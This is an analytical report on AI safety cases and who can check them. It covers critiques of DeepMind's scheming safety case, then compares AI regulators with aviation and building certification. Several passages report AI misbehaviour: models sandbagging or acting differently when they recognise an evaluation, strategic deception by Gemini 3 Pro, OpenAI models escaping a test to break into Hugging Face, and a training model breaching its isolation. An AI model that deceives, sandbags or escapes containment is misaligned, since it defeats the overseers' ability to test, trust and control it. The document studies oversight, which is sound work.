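The reviewers objected to the comparison with employees. DeepMind claimed in its diagram that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". But ordinary controls can fail without anyone hiding anything, as they did in two faulty software releases. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after code it deployed sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

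The CrowdStrike case alone refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example, since its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both were accidents, so if DeepMind narrowed its premise to people who set out to cause severe harm, neither would count directly against it. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader concealed huge unauthorised bets, and that case fits deliberate wrongdoing better.

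But a narrower premise would support only a narrower conclusion, because two of the four routes to harm that the reviewers identified don't require scheming. In one, staff rely on AI for more and more of their work until they no longer understand that work well enough to notice a serious fault. In the other, an employee gives an AI agent far more access than its task requires. Tests for stealth and awareness would not reveal either danger, so a regulator could accept everything DeepMind argued about scheming and still not know whether the model was safe to use inside Google.

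The comparison with employees also depends on people watching an AI as closely as they watch each other. AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than anyone can read, and a company has financial reasons to let them work without close supervision. DeepMind raised several of these points itself. In its own tests, models had swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time.

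### How much the test results prove

Two of the reviewers weighed the tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without some ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails it 30% of the time. A failure is then about three times as likely if the ability is missing, and a reviewer who began undecided should become 76% confident that it is. If the test matches real use so poorly that even a model with the ability fails 70% of the time, the same failure should raise the reviewer's confidence only to 58%.

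Barrett and colleagues published verbal grades instead of numbers like these because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for DeepMind's narrow claims that, on its own tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth or reliably show the kinds of awareness those tasks measured. They found only weak support for the broad claims that the model lacked these abilities in actual use, and the safety case depends on those broad claims. The two reviewers valued the exercise for making them look at the evidence from different angles, but said the grades were "not directly useful".

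Part of the weakness came from counting similar tests as separate ones. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought there were about three distinct tests. If each independent failure doubled the odds that the model lacked awareness, eleven failures would multiply those odds by 2¹¹, or 2,048, while three would multiply them by eight.

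The stealth tests were more varied, but only two of the five gave DeepMind's claim much support. A third depended as much on planning as on stealth, and the reviewers thought the last two were weak evidence against the claim. The reviewers could work this out from the published descriptions, but they needed to know how AI tests work.

### Why failing a test may not show inability

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails may still have the ability. Better instructions or supporting software might let it pass a few months later. It may also have understood its situation but not used its tools well enough to finish. DeepMind's awareness tests record what a model does, so they can't distinguish a model that didn't notice something from one that noticed but didn't act.

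A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no measures to rule it out. They considered the argument circular because a model with some awareness of its situation could have a reason to score badly on a test of awareness, and DeepMind would then treat the low score as proof that the model lacked that awareness. Barrett and colleagues offer no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. They fault DeepMind for not proving that it didn't, but it may be impossible for any developer to prove this.

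*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models sometimes recognise a simulated scenario as an evaluation, and usually act more safely when they do. If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a less reliable guide to how it will behave in real use. These experiments measured how the models tend to behave, not what they are able to do.

Tests can also miss a capability because the model rarely succeeds at using it. If a model succeeds at something with probability p on each independent try, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 3/p. Google ran most of its later stealth and awareness tests 50 times per model. A model that failed all 50 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of almost 6%.

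Barrett and colleagues write that engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the same formula, that would take about three billion trials without a failure, all representative of real use. Barrett and colleagues know of no way to show such a low probability by testing a system only from the outside. They think a developer also needs other evidence, such as analysis of the design, records of how the system was built and experience in operation.

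### What safety engineers object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York make a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general. They say that AI researchers took the safety case from established industries but left out much of the practice behind it. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". AI developers tend to finish a model, look for dangerous behaviour and then argue that they found none.

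Work on a conventional safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. The engineers list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the others and record who accepted the risk that remains. For an AI model, that record might cover the choice to keep material about weapons out of the training data, or the decision whether to adopt a design whose reasoning is harder for people to read. Feakins and colleagues warn that a document written only at the end can become "paper safety", a formality that approves what the company has already decided.

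They also criticise the focus on catastrophe, asking whether a model's badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars. An engineer would log it as a hazard much earlier and then ask how much harm it could do.

Their objection affects the argument for using safety cases at all. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. But those industries built that record with the whole practice, so AI developers who adopt only the final document can't expect the same results.

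The work that Feakins and colleagues criticise already contains some answers. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework later AI safety cases have built on, said that they were concentrating on deployment decisions and that others could adapt the framework to training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life.

Defenders can also argue that AI is different. An aircraft engineer knows how a thicker spar affects a wing, but AI developers often can't say how a training choice will affect a model's aims. An AI reviewer may therefore learn less from records of careful development than an aviation regulator would, and tests of the finished model may be the best evidence available. Feakins and colleagues accept some of this. They expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on AI models, and they credit the AI researchers with rigorous testing and a valuable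 way of thinking about release decisions. They also see rough equivalents of their own tools in what AI companies already publish, such as reports on a model's risks and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

This defence explains why tests matter so much, but it doesn't justify leaving out everything else. Barrett and colleagues' third counter-case lists things a regulator could ask about without understanding how training shapes a model. The regulator could find out whether the released version is the one that was tested, who in the company can stop a release, and whether the model could have interfered with the software that tested it. Answering these questions requires access to the company more than deep knowledge of machine learning.

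The two groups of critics come from the same engineering tradition, so their agreement is less significant than agreement between unrelated groups would be. Some of their objections also concern notation. For instance, both dislike diagrams that attach evidence directly to a claim with no argument in between. But the missing argument mattered in the awareness tests, where it was the reason to think that changing a configuration file had much to do with severe harm.

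### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

By the time the review came out in April 2026, Google had already reused the argument for a newer model. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges, roughly matching the 2.5 models. Over the same period, Google's models went from solving six of twelve hard hacking challenges to solving eleven. One of the doubts DeepMind had disclosed was that a model with extraordinary skill in another area, such as hacking, might cause harm without needing much stealth.

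Google described its use of the stealth and awareness tests as exploratory and set no formal standard for an acceptable result, but the argument still influenced how it interpreted other evidence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. It had run those tests on a slightly earlier version of the model and expected the final one to perform similarly. That expectation may well have been right, but an outsider could not check it.

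Ten days before the review appeared, Google made stealth and situational awareness a "Tracked Capability Level" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The level is part of a new lower tier for risks that are significant but may fall short of severe. A model that reaches it gets periodic assessments of the remaining risk from misalignment, including the risk from sensitive uses inside Google. Google requires a safety case only at higher, "critical" levels, such as when AI has substantially sped up AI research, so a model could reach the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness without needing one.

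Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on loss of control, with a separate list of key assumptions. Its assessment of weapons risks includes a section on deliberate underperformance. On 28 October 2026, Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) what Google called its strongest model yet, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks. DeepMind had expected its 2025 safety case to hold for four months, and a single round of outside review took three months.

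## What AI regulators can demand and whom they have to judge it

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from what the company had published, because they had no power to demand more. A law can give officials that power. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws covering the most capable AI models, but none requires a developer to get permission before releasing one.

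Building authorities can usually withhold a permit, and construction can't lawfully start without one. Most public bodies that deal with frontier AI can only receive documents, or test models that companies choose to share.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of these bodies. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation that the Office can request. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks developers must address.

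In July 2025 the Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Most leading developers have signed it, but Meta refused. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer gives the Office a framework that explains how the company assesses and limits risk in general. The developer also gives the Office a report on the particular model, which should normally arrive by the time the model goes on the market.

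In the model report, the developer has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and say under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, though the Code doesn't require the explicit chain of claims and evidence that let outsiders critique DeepMind's argument in detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to writing such a justification with advice from an internal group and, "as available and appropriate", from outside experts.

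The Code also tells developers to have their models tested by qualified independent evaluators, whom the developers choose. A developer can skip these tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is probably necessary while so few people can do the work, but it also means that a shortage of experts reduces what developers have to do.

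The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that the Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, have a model taken off the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in yearly sales could owe €600 million.

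Still, the Office doesn't approve the model report, and the model can be on sale while officials are reading the report. A building official can refuse a design because the engineer hasn't convinced them, but the AI Office has to evaluate a model and find what the Act calls a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can force the developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also act if the developer has broken its obligations, such as the duty to keep proper documentation. In either case, officials have to make their own argument, which takes more knowledge than finding a flaw in someone else's.

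The AI Office began with formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

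The unit that uses these powers has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to read every report. If the unit spent half its time on reviews the size of the DeepMind one, at four person-months each, it could finish 54 a year. But that would leave no time to rerun tests, and the team may lack some of the expertise needed.

The Act lets the Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical work on AI safety.

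### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a shorter report with each new model that discloses how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and they normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

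The Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. SB 53 gives it no power to reject a framework or stop a release, and doesn't require it to employ anyone who could judge a framework. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that publishes no framework, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own framework.

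So the developer writes much of the standard that the state then holds it to. Fire engineers have a similar advantage where the code leaves them to propose their own pass mark, but the building authority can at least reject it.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* both for SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It defines a severe harm as one incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It sorts models into three tiers for most types of risk. For loss of control, a tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. A tier 3 model is so aware of its situation and so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

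Anyone at the Office of Emergency Services could confirm that OpenAI has published these tiers, but deciding whether a model belongs in tier 2 or tier 3 would take the same skills as judging DeepMind's stealth tests. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and places models in tiers by "holistic judgment", so an outsider has no fixed calculation to repeat.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Even under the original ban, developers would have judged the risk first and needed no permit, and the state could only have sued afterwards.

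Under the amended law, developers will publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. California has no equivalent. The office will publish a report each year and could build up knowledge if it hires people who can follow the technical arguments, but it won't be able to refuse a model.

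### The institutes that test models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have more technical expertise than either state office, but neither is a regulator. Their arrangements with developers to test models before release are voluntary.

AISI belongs to the British government's science and technology department. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops the fire simulation program that most fire engineers use. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024.

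Because the testing is voluntary, developers can release a model before the testers have finished. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how this happened with an OpenAI model in April 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards against using the model for hacking, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test whether the safeguards worked in the final version. Transformer concluded that the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they did.

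OpenAI may have been right about the fix. AISI had staff who could have checked it, but it could not make the company wait for them to do so. A building official in that position would leave the application open until the check was done.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has asked companies to organise their own checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

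*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of control set out in the two-page document. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from the other three layers.

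The Accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed them with Trump's AI task force in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
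| A public timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The White House published the dates on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks to hire an auditor. The auditor has no deadline for finishing and may start work before the company has set the minimum standards for the controls being audited.

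No document from any of the four layers goes to the government. The auditor reports its findings to the board of the company that hired it, so for now an official who wanted to read an audit would have to ask for it. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and a regulator could then use the reports and auditors that already exist.

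### OpenAI's plans for safety cases

OpenAI proposed going further than the Accord in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI was still writing the framework, and it doubted that an AI safety case could yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases for training would partly address the York safety engineers' objection that AI developers write safety cases only once the model is finished.

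The company already reviews models and their safeguards in stages under its policy *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. A model starts in research, where engineers train and test it in isolation. It then moves to internal deployment, where staff use it for real work, and finally to outside customers. It must pass a safety review before each move.

The people who review the evidence work for OpenAI or sit on its board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, describes much the same arrangement for the new reviews. It adds that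 the advisory group may check the decisions made at each stage, which suggests it doesn't check all of them.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, understands that the committee has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a model's release. In late 2025 the committee's chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, so at least one member could follow a technical argument.

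This is the nearest thing in American AI to a building permit, since a model has to pass a review and somebody can refuse it. But OpenAI submits the model, reviews it and decides whether to approve it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot in which four outside organisations will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They can assess the evidence, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

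Internal reviewers can act faster than regulators. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A government office that learns of incidents through written reports could not have acted that fast, but it could have decided whether the company was ready to resume.

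### Who can refuse

The next table compares these bodies with a building authority.

| Body | Safety documents it receives | Testing | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building authority | The design report, before construction | Can ask for more analysis, but seldom reruns it | Yes, by withholding the permit |
| EU AI Office | Framework and model report, usually by the release date | Can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it | No approval needed, but it can restrict or withdraw a model |
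| State offices in California and New York | Incident reports; in California, also summaries of internal risk | Neither law gives them a testing programme | None |
| AISI and CAISI | Whatever the developer shares | Yes, with the developer's agreement | None |
| Auditors under the Accord | Whatever the company that hires them provides | Can assess the company's controls | None |
| OpenAI's board committee | Internal reviews and recommendations | Relies on company staff and outside testers | Yes, but only for OpenAI's models |

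China comes closer to requiring a permit. Since 2023, a company offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can refuse it. The review is mostly about forbidden content. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical thresholds, including that at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. An official can check such a threshold without understanding how the model works, much as a building inspector can measure the distance to an exit, but the result is little help in judging whether the model could escape its developer's control.

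A permit for release would also miss some of the danger, because an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, whereas a new building holds few people until it opens. The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. California's summaries of internal risk at least cover the testing period, although they go to an office that can't order a company to stop.

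### Pay

A regulator with more power would still have to hire people who could use it. Buhl and colleagues suggested paying government reviewers more than usual, and AISI already does so by adding a technical allowance to civil service salaries. In 2025 it advertised pay for researchers and engineers of about £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $190,000). Most American federal employees on the general pay scale could earn no more than $195,200 that year.

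In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness, who would run the programme that assesses its most dangerous models. The salary alone was nearly three times the most that AISI was offering the specialists who might have to check that person's work. The post was senior, so this comparison exaggerates the pay gap for ordinary staff.

AISI has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, so some experts will evidently accept less money to work for a government. Access to unreleased models and the chance to do research probably help. A licensing office that mostly read documents would have less to offer these experts.

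## Relying on the developer's own experts or on certifiers it pays

A regulator that can't hire enough experts can leave part of the judgement to others. In American aviation, engineers employed by the manufacturer approve much of a new airliner on the government's behalf. Builders in England can hire a private firm to check their plans and inspect the site. Some American lawmakers now want the government to license private organisations to judge frontier AI models.

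### Company engineers who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before American airlines can fly passengers in it. As Spinardi explains, the agency realised that its own staff could not keep up with every technology in an aircraft, so it appoints senior engineers from the industry as its representatives. The manufacturer pays them, but they review tests and analyses for the FAA and can declare that part of a design meets the regulations. The FAA chooses which of these decisions about compliance to make itself.

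Spinardi quotes the sociologist John Downer, who argues that FAA officials "quietly assess the people who build aeroplanes in lieu of assessing actual aeroplanes". An official who can't check a calculation may still be able to tell whether the engineer who signed it is careful and honest.

In 2016, Spinardi thought that relying on the developer's own experts worked in aviation for three reasons. The people who develop the technology know best how to judge it. Manufacturers have a lot to lose, because a crash can kill hundreds of people and news reports usually name the maker of the aircraft. Designs also change slowly. After metal fatigue brought down Comets, the first jet airliners, in the 1950s, manufacturers became wary of radical changes, so the safety record of older aircraft is a good guide to the safety of new ones. Spinardi was less confident about fire engineering, where many designers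 work for small firms that may not last as long as the buildings they design.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered new flight control software, MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added the software because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

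By then Boeing had more control over the FAA's representatives than the older system had allowed. Since 2009 the company itself had held the delegated powers, and it picked and managed the employees who used them. About 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about Boeing's MCAS software and been too little involved to assess it independently. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in the design. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers did not.

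In its final report in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator session but never reported it to the agency. In that session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

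So Spinardi's point about insiders was right, but their knowledge was no use to a regulator who didn't receive it.

Boeing's reputation was also at stake, as he supposed. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months, and the crisis cost the company more than $20 billion. But before the crashes that loss was only a possibility, while the cost of extra training was set by contract. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737.

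Slow change also had a drawback, because a familiar design attracts less scrutiny. The FAA approved the MAX as an update to an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more training.

Congress kept delegation. Flying remained very safe overall, and the FAA could hardly have replaced 1,500 engineers. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it at large manufacturers and to assign them FAA advisers they can consult directly. Supervisors who interfere with these individuals' work face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design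 features. Any of the last three rules might have exposed the ten-second result.

An expert panel requested by Congress examined Boeing again in February 2024. It found that the company had restructured the unit so that managers had fewer chances to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks.

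### Self-certification in Sweden and Norway

Sweden and Norway rely even more heavily on the people responsible for a building. Meacham's study for the Scottish Government explains that in Sweden the person paying for the construction must ensure it complies with the regulations. The municipal committee that gives permission to start mostly approves a plan for how the builder will check the work. If the builder has nobody competent to show compliance, the committee can require them to hire a certified expert for particular checks. This system may partly explain why one of the fire service reviewers in Johansson's warehouse experiment simply trusted the engineers' calculations.

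Norway approves firms in advance, at one of three levels, based on their quality management systems. This has caused trouble in fire design, because it isn't clear who decides when the fire service disagrees with the designer. An authority that delegates the judgement still needs someone who can settle disputes about it.

Meacham did not think fire engineering was mature enough for individuals to certify their own designs. He could imagine letting whole firms do it if they proved their competence in every relevant field, submitted to outside audits and gave staff a confidential way to report problems. Boeing had far more expertise than a typical fire consultancy, but its representatives could still have benefited from a confidential way to report problems.

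### Private certifiers in England

England opened building control to private firms under the Building Act 1984. The National House Building Council, which also sells warranties on new homes, was the only private inspector until 1997. For most projects, a developer can now choose either the local council or one of around 80 private firms to check the plans, inspect the work and issue the final certificate.

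Both therefore compete for business from the people they regulate. The Royal Academy of Engineering told an official review in 2017 that this "generates significant conflicts of interest", because private inspectors want repeat business from the owners and contractors who hire them.

Councils also lost expertise. According to the academy's evidence, quoted in Meacham's study for the Scottish Government, private inspectors have little power to enforce the rules, so they have to refer serious breaches to the council. But as work moved to private firms, many councils no longer had the staff to act on those referrals and could not recover the cost. The academy added that councils which see fewer projects are worse at spotting new trends in construction, so the regulations fall behind. An AI regulator that left every assessment to private verifiers could fail to keep up with the technology in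 the same way.

The Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in June 2017, is often cited in this debate. The council's own building control department, not a private inspector, had checked the refurbishment that covered the tower in combustible cladding. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the department had failed in its duty to ensure the design complied with the regulations and bore considerable responsibility for the danger.

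The inquiry still blamed commercial interests for part of the wider problem. Private inspectors had a reason to please clients, and so did councils, because they faced competition. Many clients, contractors and architects had come to see building control as a source of advice and help. The inquiry also criticised the National House Building Council for being unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how much combustible insulation builders were putting on tall blocks.

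Parliament had already ended the choice for the riskiest buildings, mainly tall blocks of flats, which have gone to a national Building Safety Regulator since 2023. The government then asked the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), chaired by the engineer Judith Hackitt, to look at the remaining buildings. In May 2026 the panel reported that competition can push fees too low to pay for proper checks. Some house types and extensions were inspected only once, at completion, and structural defects went unnoticed.

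The panel also heard that private firms sometimes put off formal action to protect a commercial relationship. Only councils can order a builder to stop, so a firm that wants enforcement has to hand the whole project to the council, often late and in poor condition. Councils also take over work when private firms close, as the Assent Group did. They struggle to keep experienced inspectors because private firms can pay more than council pay scales allow.

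Hackitt's panel concluded that nobody designing a system from scratch would let developers choose their own regulator. It wants a few large public bodies, independent of councils, to take over the legal duties and decide who checks each project, based on competence, capacity and risk. Private firms would keep doing much of the checking. For a time developers could state a preference, but the public bodies would decide. They would also issue the completion certificates and pay their staff market salaries.

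These changes need new laws and will take several years. *Sewers* (2026), a UK Parliament written answer about drainage inspections, shows that on 20 October the government was still promising a full response "in due course". The government had made £55 million available to build up the workforce.

### The defence of private certification

New South Wales considered the same evidence of conflict and kept its private certifiers. George Maltabarow reviewed the system in 2013 and found that about half of approvals for complex buildings involved some engineered solutions. Installers certified their own fire safety work, so in effect the owner or developer decided who was competent to do it. The state had no accreditation for fire engineers, and Maltabarow doubted that any one professional would be competent in more than one or two specialist areas, such as sprinklers, smoke control and structures.

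Michael Lambert carried out a broader review in 2015. He accepted that certifiers' duty to the public conflicted with their need to stay on good terms with builders, and he wanted urgent reform of how the state regulated fire safety systems. But he believed most certifiers were trying to do the job properly. He considered replacing private certification but decided it was better to make certifiers more accountable. He thought part of the problem was that nobody had set out clearly what a certifier was supposed to do, so he proposed a practice guide that the state could hold certifiers to and an agreement on how they should work with councils.

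Lambert was right that councils are not automatically better, as Grenfell later showed. A state that abolished private certification would also have to find many inspectors quickly. But his remedy depends on officials noticing when a certifier does poor work, and they may not notice poor fire safety work until there is a fire.

On Christmas Eve 2018, residents had to leave Opal Tower, a new 36-storey block in Sydney, after its concrete cracked. The main faults were structural, so the case is only weak evidence about fire certification. But it was one of several that led New South Wales to take back some of the power to refuse approval. While the state kept private certifiers, a 2020 law allows its officials to inspect apartment buildings themselves and block the certificate that lets people move in.

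### Licensed verifiers for AI

Fathom, an American nonprofit, wants a form of private certification for AI. A government would set safety goals and authorise several independent verification organisations, which would work out how to test whether a developer had met those goals. Developers could volunteer for certification, and the state could give certified developers some protection if they were later sued. Fathom takes no money from AI developers, but it helped to create this model and campaigns for it.

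California's SB 813 started out close to that plan. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an earlier version, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. In August 2026 they also dropped a proposed state AI safety commission and the minimum standards the state would have written, according to BSA, a software industry group that still opposed the bill.

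Governor Gavin Newsom signed what was left of the bill on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for verifiers. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors starting in 2029.

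According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Fathom says Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot with up to five verifiers, in which a developer that passes verification could use the result as evidence in court.

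The most ambitious proposal is a July 2026 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers developers that in the past three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted documents. The verifier would have to report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and disclose any limits on what it could see. The bill would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

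The bill had not come to a vote by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills passed by committee had reached the House floor.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | What public officials still do |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners in the US, since the 2020 law | The manufacturer, with FAA approval of each person | Certify the aircraft, and keep any finding they choose |
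| Most buildings in England | The developer | Enforce the rules through councils |
| Hackitt panel's plan for England | A public body | Assign the work, issue the final certificate and enforce |
| SB 813 in California | The AI developer, if it wants an audit | Decide who qualifies as a verifier |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The AI developer, from a licensed list | License verifiers and receive their reports |

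Supporters argue in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that government can't simply pay its own institute to run the tests, because good enough tests don't exist yet. Fathom expects competing verifiers to improve their methods faster than a law could. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

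The shortage of good tests also makes verifiers hard to license. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how difficult it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Before granting a licence, officials would have to judge whether the applicant's methods were adequate, which would require much of the expertise that verifiers are meant to supply. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face would give officials some evidence for revoking licences, but failures are uncommon, and a weak verifier could keep its licence for years if nothing went visibly wrong.

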